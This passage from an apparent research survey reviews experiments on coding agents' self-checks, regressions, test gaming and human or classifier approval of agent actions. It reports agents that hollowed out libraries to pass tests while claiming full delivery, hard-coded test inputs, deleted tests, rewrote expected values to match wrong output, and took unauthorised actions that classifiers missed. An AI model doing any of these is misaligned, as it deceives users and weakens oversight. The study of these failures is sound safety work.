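Thangarajah and colleagues cite a study at the software company Atlassian, where engineers approved 82% of the plans an AI system wrote for 663 real work items. The approval rate alone doesn't show how many of the approved plans were sound, or whether the engineers' objections to the others led to better code. To measure the value of correction, researchers would need to run the same agent on each plan before and after a developer edited it, and compare the results on hidden tests.

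The file trees in LoLBench suggest that correction could help a great deal when the person knows which parts of the system the agent has missed. But that information came from a finished solution, and a developer reading a plan would rarely know as much. The experiments with incomplete workflows also suggest that a developer who deletes a step that looks unnecessary could make the result worse than if the agent had no plan.

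These benchmarks also score only the finished work, so they can't show whether a plan, corrected or not, makes dangerous actions less likely.

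## Experiments on agents that check their own work

A *self-check* is any test or inspection that an agent runs on its own work. Weaker models used to skip it. Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, had six models build the same small web service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried out its finished program in every run, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. Newer agents run tests before almost every submission, so the main question now is how reliably a passing self-check indicates correct work. Researchers measure this with *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees. A *silent miss* is work that an agent submits as finished but that fails the hidden tests.

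### Twenty requests in a row

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one request on code that people wrote and grade the result once. In ordinary use, the next request starts from the code the agent left. Cuadron and Gupta built BOBA-Bench to measure what happens when nobody checks the work between requests.

They took the requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Wherever the developers had changed a program and its tests together, the new tests could serve as hidden tests, provided that they failed before the change and passed after it. A model then wrote a description of each change from the tests, without access to the developers' code, and three models from different companies had to accept the wording. Twenty such requests in a row form a *chain*, and the benchmark has 280 chains. Each request goes like this:

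1. The agent receives the description in a new conversation, along with the project as the previous request left it.
2. It edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes, and submits when it considers the work finished.
3. A separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, and records the result.
4. The agent gets no feedback, and the next request follows whether or not the tests passed.

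A chain counts as complete if the project passes every hidden test after the twentieth request. Ten models attempted each chain eight times in the same minimal harness. On average, they completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (67%) and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest (39%). Agents got through only 39% of chains without a mistake, roughly what the compounding formula predicts. Four of the models also ran in Codex, OpenHands and a third harness, and none of them completed more chains there.

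The models completed only 66% to 84% of requests inside the chains, down from 95%, mostly because of earlier mistakes. Across 55,545 graded requests, the agent made a new mistake on 8.6%. On another 18.3%, it made no new mistake, but tests still failed because of an earlier one. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of these failures. When Cuadron and Gupta used models to look for the causes of 4,787 failed requests, the models attributed 795 to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. The headline figures therefore probably understate the agents' reliability somewhat.

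### Who wrote the code, and whether it had passed

The drop might occur because agents write code that is hard to extend, or because they leave mistakes that spoil later work. To separate these explanations, Cuadron and Gupta varied the code that an agent started from. In the first setting, the developers had written it. In the second, the agent had written it and retried each request until the hidden tests passed. In the third, the agent's code contained one silent miss. The table shows how often five models failed the next request in each setting.

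| Model | Developers' code | Agent's verified code | Agent's code with one silent miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.9% | 7.2% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 6.0% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 30.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.8% | 10.4% | 29.3% |

Across the eleven models in that comparison, agents did only one percentage point worse on their own verified code than on the developers' code. A single silent miss made failure three to five times as common. The last column counts only failures of the new request's own tests, so this increase does not include the earlier mistake itself.

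Part of that gap comes from the requests, because agents tend to make mistakes in the difficult parts of a project, where the next request is often hard too. Cuadron and Gupta therefore had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. The failure rates were still 9 to 19 percentage points lower than after a silent miss, although for Claude Fable 5 the difference could be due to chance. The good result for agents' own code covers only code that the agent got right, so it is weak evidence about projects where the agent never succeeds.

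### How a mistake gets past the agent's tests

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed their hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%).

Of the agent's first mistakes in a chain, 44% were *regressions*, meaning that the change broke something that had worked before. The broken feature was usually one the agent had built for an earlier request. For example, in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, request 8 was to add three markers that a programmer can write above a function to turn it into a command. GPT-5.6 did this correctly, and each marker worked by itself. Request 9 was to make the markers work together on one function.

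By then the agent was in a new conversation. It searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve, found that the markers were only one commit old, and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then rewrote two of the markers so that they no longer worked alone. All 41 application tests in the project passed because they didn't include the hidden tests for request 8. Two of those hidden tests failed from that point to the end of the chain. Five of the other nine models handled the same request correctly on their first attempt.

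Agents seem to do better when they remember earlier work. In another version of the experiment, one conversation ran through the whole chain. Claude Fable 5 completed 66% of chains without a failed request in that version, against 36% with a new conversation for each request. GPT-5.6 improved less, from 33% to 44%. The comparison is rough because the scoring rules also differed, but it suggests that agents fail more often when teams start a new conversation for each request to keep the history short.

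### Asking models to judge finished code

An agent might find mistakes that another agent missed in its own work. Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 wrong implementations from the chains and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Ten models then reviewed every implementation without knowing which model had written it. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write tests before accepting or rejecting it.

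The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models accepted only 40% to 55%, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Each OpenAI model accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of the other models'.

The reviewer's task was hard because each wrong implementation had already got past its author, so the obvious slips were mostly gone. Some implementations had presumably failed only because a hidden test was too strict, which no reviewer could have known. The 53% therefore applies to the mistakes that remain after a self-check, which are the ones a team adds a reviewer to catch. It doesn't show that a reviewing model misses half of all ordinary mistakes.

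### What one message from outside adds

Someone who runs a program can often tell that it is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta imitated this with a message saying only that verification had failed and that the agent should fix the project. After each failed request except the last, the agent received this message with the original description and had one chance to repair the project before the next request. The table shows the change for four of the ten models and for the average.

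| Model | Chains completed | Chains in which a working test broke |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% → 73.9% | 21.1% → 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% → 53.9% | 35.0% → 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% → 68.6% | 31.8% → 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% → 44.6% | 41.1% → 50.0% |
| Average of all ten | 51% → 59% | 35% → 41% |

The message raised completion for every model, by 1 to 22 points, but it also raised the share of chains with a newly broken test by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the newly broken tests to the repair starting in a new conversation, where the agent has to relearn its own code before it can fix it.

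More specific feedback worked better. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its misses when the message named the failing tests and 17% when it didn't. Repeating the vague message up to four times raised the repair rate from 17% to only 29%. But agents changed more code in response to the specific message, so they broke working tests more often. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a working test in 12% of repairs after the specific message, compared with 7% after the vague one.

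After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on verified code, which is a good reason to try out a feature before asking for the next one. The person checking can make some mistakes. In a smaller experiment with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, but wrongly rejecting half of them erased most of the gain.

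The rise to 59% depends on nearly ideal detection of mistakes, since the message was based on hidden tests that already existed. A person trying out the program would miss some of the mistakes those tests catch. But a person can usually describe what went wrong, and the results for named tests suggest that this helps more than a message that says only "failed".

### One feature, built in stages

The requests in a BOBA-Bench chain come from the same project but may have little to do with each other. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on features that grow in stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for files. The benchmark has 73 such tasks in four programming languages, with 2 to 10 stages each. Agents kept the same conversation throughout and, as in BOBA-Bench, did not see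 the results of the hidden tests. Nine of the ten agents ran in Claude Code and the other in Codex.

The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and finished with a fully working feature in 28.5%. The developers' version of each stage changed a median of 426 lines, compared with 73 for BOBA-Bench requests. This difference in size probably explains why the agents often failed even the first stage.

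| Stages | Share that met the hidden tests for the new behaviour |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Ending with a passing self-check | 52.7% |
| Ending with a failing self-check | 45.2% |
| Ending with a passing self-check, after a failed stage | 24.5% |

A passing self-check was thus only a slightly better sign than a failing one. The last row is low because in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent built on the earlier error without noticing it. Agents noticed the error in 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them, so they had far more trouble finding their mistakes than fixing them.

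Agents also tended to explain away failing self-checks. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with one, the agent blamed something unrelated or an earlier problem. It could have tested this claim by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but did so in only 23 of the 321 cases.

Misreading the request was a common cause of false confidence. Wang and colleagues found 239 stages in which the agent had started from sound code, tested every requirement and seen its tests pass, but failed the hidden tests. In just over half, the agent had misunderstood the specification or got the logic wrong. To check whether the hidden tests were fair, they examined 60 of these cases. The specification stated the expected result in 34 and implied it in 12 more. In the other 14, the agent could have inferred it from the existing code.

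### Why self-checks miss errors

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined failed self-checks in finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. A faulty program can produce plausible numbers, so a programmer needs good tests to expose it. They gave six models 17 finite element programming tasks and collected 249 submissions that were finished but wrong. Other models then read the record of each run and labelled what was wrong with the agent's checks, allowing several labels per run.

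| Weakness in the self-check | Submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It left out relevant cases | 182 (73%) | The agent tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| It tested only general properties | 175 (70%) | The agent took the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation that its formulas were right |
| It shared an error with the code | 71 (29%) | The agent misread a material property and used the same misreading to work out the expected results |
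| The agent changed the test to fit the code | 30 (12%) | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after its last test | 15 (6%) | The untested edit gave negative values for a quantity that can't be negative |
| It was too lenient to fail | 11 (4%) | The permitted error was larger than the expected result, so an answer of zero would have passed |

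The labels are approximate. The three judging models agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model decided the rest.

More tests based on the same misreading wouldn't catch the 71 shared errors. But these were a minority of the errors that got past the self-check, whereas shared errors were the majority in the worked example of two checks. If the finite element results are typical, a wider or stricter set of tests could catch most surviving errors.

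Writing correct code and writing good tests also proved to be different skills. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs in 87% of attempts without being able to run anything, the best result of 15 models, but only 50% of its tests accepted correct code and rejected the faulty versions. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on tests, at 83%.

### Correct code with gaps in its tests

An agent's tests can be inadequate even when its code is right. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services five times each: one for documents and payments, one for room booking, and one for equipment loans. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. The researchers then ran the agent's tests on versions of the services that each contained one of 46 planted faults, to see which tests detected them.

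The agent's own tests detected 85% of the faults on average, and a second set of tests detected 95%. The same model wrote the second set in a new conversation, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The second set did better on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one, and equally well on the other 34.

In the payment service, for instance, a customer who retries a payment sends a key that prevents a second charge. The agent correctly tied this key to the customer and not to the login session, but never tested that choice. The program worked, but a later change could have undone the choice without failing any of the agent's tests. Many of the regressions in BOBA-Bench may have happened this way, since the agent returned to its own features in a new conversation with few tests that could detect a mistake.

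GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, detected 85%, no more than the agent's own tests. It may have been the weaker model, so using a different model could still be useful. The results do show that starting fresh from the specification can help without a different model.

Independent tests also raise false alarms. Only about 1% to 2% of the verifiers' tests rejected acceptable behaviour, but a single bad test can block a release if every test must pass. Under that rule, the tests from the best-performing verifier would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. The count was 14 before the researchers corrected a fault in their test runner, which had reported tests as failed when it couldn't run them properly. An agent exposed the fault by rejecting the complaints about its code and explaining why the tests were broken.

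Hamdi and colleagues gave a separate tester agent control over submission. One agent wrote the program. The tester could run the program but not read its source code. It wrote tests from the task description and sent back comments and the names of failing tests. In one run, the first version matched a known solution almost exactly, but when the tester tried other shapes and loads, 7 of its 15 tests failed. After a correction, the tester shifted the whole edge of the structure by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved by that amount, but one didn't. This result helped the first agent find a wrong formula, and the third version was correct.

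With GPT-6 Astra writing the code and Claude Fable 5.1 testing it, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong. The estimated chance of getting a task right three times in a row was 89%, compared with 79% for the best single agent. But that single agent used a different model, and neither Astra nor Fable was tested alone with the ability to run code, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from separating writing from testing.

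### Passing the tests without doing the job

Giving an agent reliable tests creates a different risk, because it may work to pass the tests and neglect the request. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents in GitHub's Copilot CLI to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library (code that other programs can import). In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could use 222 browser tests. They received each test's name and whether it passed, but not its source code.

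A browser test needs a web page to run on, so the agent also had to build a small demonstration page for the library. But if the page itself contains the code for sorting and selecting rows, every test can pass even if the library is unused or doesn't exist.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with parts of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
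| Available, and the agent ran them | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |
| Available, but the agent never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |

The agents delivered real libraries with many gaps when they worked without the tests. When they had the tests, their scores were nearly perfect, but most of the libraries were partly hollow. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent said in its final message that it had delivered sorting, selection and resizing. To confirm that code in the hollow libraries was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled the part of the library that resizes columns. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 failed in a Claude run whose page used the library.

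The agents hadn't tampered with the tests, and the task description clearly asked for reusable parts. In half of the runs with tests, the instructions also described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude Opus 4.7 kept its library in use in all three runs with that warning, but bypassed part of it in two of the three runs without the warning. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in every run where it used the tests. The study shows that agents can bypass their own libraries under fair conditions, but not how common this is, because it had few runs and newer models have since replaced the two it tested.

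The same could happen with the login limit. If the tests use only the web form, an agent could put the lock in the form's code and leave the login function unchanged. Someone sending requests directly to the server would then bypass the lock.

In other experiments, agents exploited tests more openly, a behaviour researchers call *test gaming*. Sion and April describe two of these experiments. In SpecBench, agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones that combined several features, and some agents had hard-coded the test inputs into their programs. The gap between visible and hidden test results grew with program size. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradicted the written request, so an agent could pass them only by taking a shortcut. Some agents deleted tests, and others redefined basic operations such as comparison.

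### When an outside check is available

These benchmarks lack help that many real projects provide. A developer's project may already have thousands of tests, a compiler and a server that builds every change, all of which check code independently of the agent's own judgment. When Cuadron and Gupta left the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with usable results. In the finite element tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate rose from 33% to 66% when it could run and revise its programs, although another model became no more consistent.

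Research on earlier models reached similar conclusions. According to Hamdi and colleagues, studies from 2024 found that models could correct a program using the results of running it, but that the gains were often modest once researchers accounted for the cost. Repairs succeeded more often when the feedback came from a stronger model or a human programmer.

What an outside check can catch depends on what someone has already specified:

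- A compiler or type checker is available for most large projects and detects missing functions and mismatched data. This would have prevented many failures in FeatureArc, where 18% of the stages that failed the tests for new behaviour did so because those tests wouldn't even compile with the agent's code. The agent had often left out or misnamed something that the specification named. But code that compiles can still do the wrong thing.
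- Existing tests protect old behaviour, as far as earlier developers thought to test it. They offer the least protection for features that an agent has just added, unless somebody writes tests for those as well.
- Tests for new behaviour are an outside check only if their author didn't take the expected results from the agent's code or its reading of the request. A person can write them, or a separate agent can work from the specification.
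- A proof checker gives the strongest assurance, as in the Lean project with a thousand agents, but few ordinary applications have the precise specification it needs.

Cuadron and Gupta estimate that each round of hidden tests costs about a tenth of a cent, and a round typically took 16 or 17 seconds. Most of the expense of checking comes from deciding what the right behaviour is and writing it down.

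A verifier can help with that part by asking questions. In Sion and April's experiment, verifiers that started from the specification alone raised at least one unresolved point in 91% of runs, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. None asked whether an administrator could read other people's documents. For the login limit, a useful question would be whether the rule also covers the phone app.

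## Experiments with human and automated approvers

Hidden tests check an agent's finished code, not whether anyone would have stopped a dangerous command along the way. In Turan's model, even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of dangerous actions. The people Anthropic tested stopped a smaller share from the start.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. For comparison, the classifier behind Claude Code's auto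 mode judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the counts 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the other counts follow by subtraction. The testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it let through, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is another case of shared misses, presumably because some commands looked less alarming to both.

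Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan assumed this kind of decline, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore not be enough by itself. The decline may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't mention randomizing when the dangerous commands appeared, and without that, people who click through quickly could be overrepresented among the late cases.

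### How far the result carries over

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points. It is less certain that the figure applies outside the test setting. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

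The dangerous commands were also planted, which probably made them easier to recognise, especially for a classifier that checks whether the user asked for them. In real work, a dangerous command usually arises from the task and looks like a sensible next step, as with the agent that deleted shared branches during a clean-up. The announcement gives no examples, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also gives no figure for harmless commands refused in the experiment, which matters because an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%.

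Finally, Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to justify making auto mode the default. A separate vendor recorded the testers' answers, which offers some protection against bias, but nobody else has repeated the study. The gap is so large that even if developers on their own projects were four times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command, they would stop only 54%, compared with the classifier's 89%. The experiment is good evidence that routinely clicking through prompts gives little protection. It is much weaker evidence about engineers who carefully check a few commands on an important system, and Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

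Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reaches a similar view from outside the company in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But the classifier still let through 11% of the commands, and Willison wants more independent confirmation, particularly of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attackers. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

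Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Unlike the experiment, this comparison used real projects, but users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was riskier. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

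### The classifier's error rates

An approver can fail by letting a dangerous action through or by blocking a harmless one. Anthropic measured both kinds of error in March 2026, using three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out of a company.

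| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, of 52 | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

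An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results on harder cases. It used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the action's target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design. Of the actions it checked, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

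Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. Still, the result shows that the classifier was weak when the danger depended on something the user hadn't said, whereas even a stranger could have recognised the August commands as dangerous. The user may know that missing information, so a human approver could do better on such tasks, but the study didn't include any. Outside testers have also tried to get harmful actions past the classifier, and some succeeded even after Anthropic strengthened it.

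### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Nearly everything an agent does is harmless, which affects what these error rates mean in practice. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Agents average about 10 actions per prompt in Anthropic's usage data, so these actions would come from roughly 1,000 prompts. The table applies the measured error rates to them.

| Approver | Dangerous actions let through, of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 |
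|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| Testers in the August experiment | 8.6 | Not reported |
| Classifier, first stage alone | 0.7 | 849 |
| Classifier, both stages | 1.7 | 40 |

With both stages, the classifier blocks about 48 actions, of which only 8 are dangerous. Five out of six blocks are therefore false alarms, even though the classifier wrongly blocks just one in 250 harmless actions. Adding the second stage lets through one more dangerous action but prevents about 800 false alarms. That trade seems sensible for most work, but poor if the extra action could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

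If the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, it misses 1.7 of ten on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. For miss rates in the plausible range of 9% to 30%, the expected number of misses is between about one and three.

The figure of 10 dangerous actions is an assumption, and the share of false alarms depends heavily on it. If there were 100, about two thirds of the blocks would be justified, but if there were only one, false alarms would outnumber justified blocks by almost 50 to 1. A count of blocks is therefore hard to interpret. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But most of those blocks could have been false alarms. A false alarm does little harm if the agent finds another way to do the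 task, and more if it gives up on something the user wanted.

### Requests in plain language

People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements.

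| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model lets some actions through and asks about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who decided on every action stopped more than half of the unrequested ones, over four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. One likely reason is that the prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the amount of money or the recipient. But participants also made only 18 decisions, 7 of them about actions nobody had requested, so they had more reason to be suspicious. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much clearer wording would help developers.

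Rules set in advance gave the weakest protection. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were then asked about. Yan can't explain why they approved more than the other groups. With a similar "ask" rule in a coding harness, someone will see a prompt, but the rule's only protection is that person's answer.

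The second arrangement also bears on whether a harness should block a risky action or ask the user about it. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three necessary ones, and participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Blocking everything flagged would have stopped all seven, but also the three necessary actions. Some approvals may have been reasonable, though. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. A rule that blocks every unrequested action would take that choice away from users.

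Supervision can help when people have a clear reason to stop the agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched agents use websites designed to trick visitors into poor choices. In 14 of the 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the tricks while supervising, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. But supervising also tired them and narrowed their attention, and some missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the screen.

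### Reviewing plans and code

A plan gives the reviewer more information than a single command, but a well-written plan can discourage scrutiny. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI assistants for daily tasks, users' involvement helped correct flawed plans and wrong actions, but it also led to misplaced trust when plans sounded plausible. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

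Reading finished code takes more time than answering a prompt, and people still miss many errors. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained an error. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

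In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example in the task description wouldn't.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. Most of the failures didn't come from skipping the review:

- In 65 cases, the participant did something beyond the required checks.
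- In 40, they examined a risk that came from the task's requirements. The others mostly reran the given example or asked the agent to "check" its own work.
- In 35, they produced a result that exposed the error.
- In 30, they recognised it as an error, and in 26 of these they fixed it. They fixed two more errors by other routes.

Participants also often didn't realize they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on the task was a better sign of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

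Participants fixed 28% of the errors in the first three tasks and 51% after seeing how those solutions had fared. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Feedback may explain the improvement, but so could practice. The errors also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% is specific to these errors. More generally, a reviewer can run several tests and feel confident without ever trying the case that would reveal the error.

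Models can find many security flaws when asked to look for them. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave AI reviewers 265 code changes that each introduced a known flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, GLM 5.3 found 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74%. Opus took about 1.4 minutes per change. These results look much better than the near-chance verdicts in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, but looking for a security flaw is a different task from deciding whether code does what the user requested. A team could reasonably use a model to search for known kinds of security flaw and still need a person to check whether the login limit covers the phone app.

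### Approving effects instead of commands

In all the permission prompts described so far, the approver has to predict what an action will do. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built after studying 290 public reports of file misuse by agents, postpones most decisions until the effects are visible. It works like this:

1. YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's real files. When a command changes, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened.
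2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.
3. If a command tries to open a file outside the permitted folders, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that particular file. The answer can become a rule for later. If nobody responds in time, YoloFS denies access.
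4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes or alter the access rules.

Suppose a script presented as a code formatter also deletes the project's documentation. A permission prompt would show only the script's name. With YoloFS, the script can run without a prompt, and the deletion then appears in the list of changes while the original files are still safe.

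Zhong and colleagues tested coding agents on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. Some commands were readable scripts, others called further scripts, and three were compiled programs without source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 prevented the damage in only one task, where it inspected the program and asked the user first. Codex asked for permission to leave its sandbox in every task, but its requests didn't reveal the hidden effects.

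With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks, although its instructions didn't tell it to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. In one of these, the agent noticed that a deployment script had copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder, but considered this ordinary. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

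The original files survived until the final review in all 11 tasks, but no user took part, so the experiment does not show that people would spot the three remaining problems. A deleted source folder should be easy to notice in a short list, but a changed setting among hundreds of edited files would be much harder. The experiment did not test that harder case, because its projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code.

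Another 112 tasks tested whether YoloFS interferes with ordinary file operations, such as copying or searching. A script answered the prompts, always allowing the action and choosing "don't ask again" when it could.

| Harness | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

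YoloFS halved the number of prompts in Claude Code without lowering its success rate, though Codex issued just as few. That count excludes the final review. For a single file operation, one review at the end would cancel that reduction, so the benefit depends on longer sessions in which one review covers many commands. But a longer session gives the user more to read at once, and people may not like waiting until the end. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task.

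YoloFS can reverse only changes to files. It cannot recall an email or undo a deployment. Nothing can make a password secret again once an agent has read it, so YoloFS asks for approval before a command opens sensitive files. In the login example, YoloFS could hold back changes to a test database stored in a local file, but it could not stop the deletion of accounts from the live database on another server.

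## Usage records and surveys of how people approve

Usage records cover people working on their own projects, but nobody knows which of the millions of requests were dangerous. The records therefore can't measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, which an experiment can do by planting one. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented to them.

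### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If most prompts are safe, the rate is a poor measure of attention. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user refuses 30 of the harmless ones for other reasons, such as to avoid wasting time. Catching the dangerous prompt would lower the user's approval rate from 97.0% to 96.9%. If ten prompts in 1,000 were dangerous, catching all of them would lower the rate by only one percentage point.

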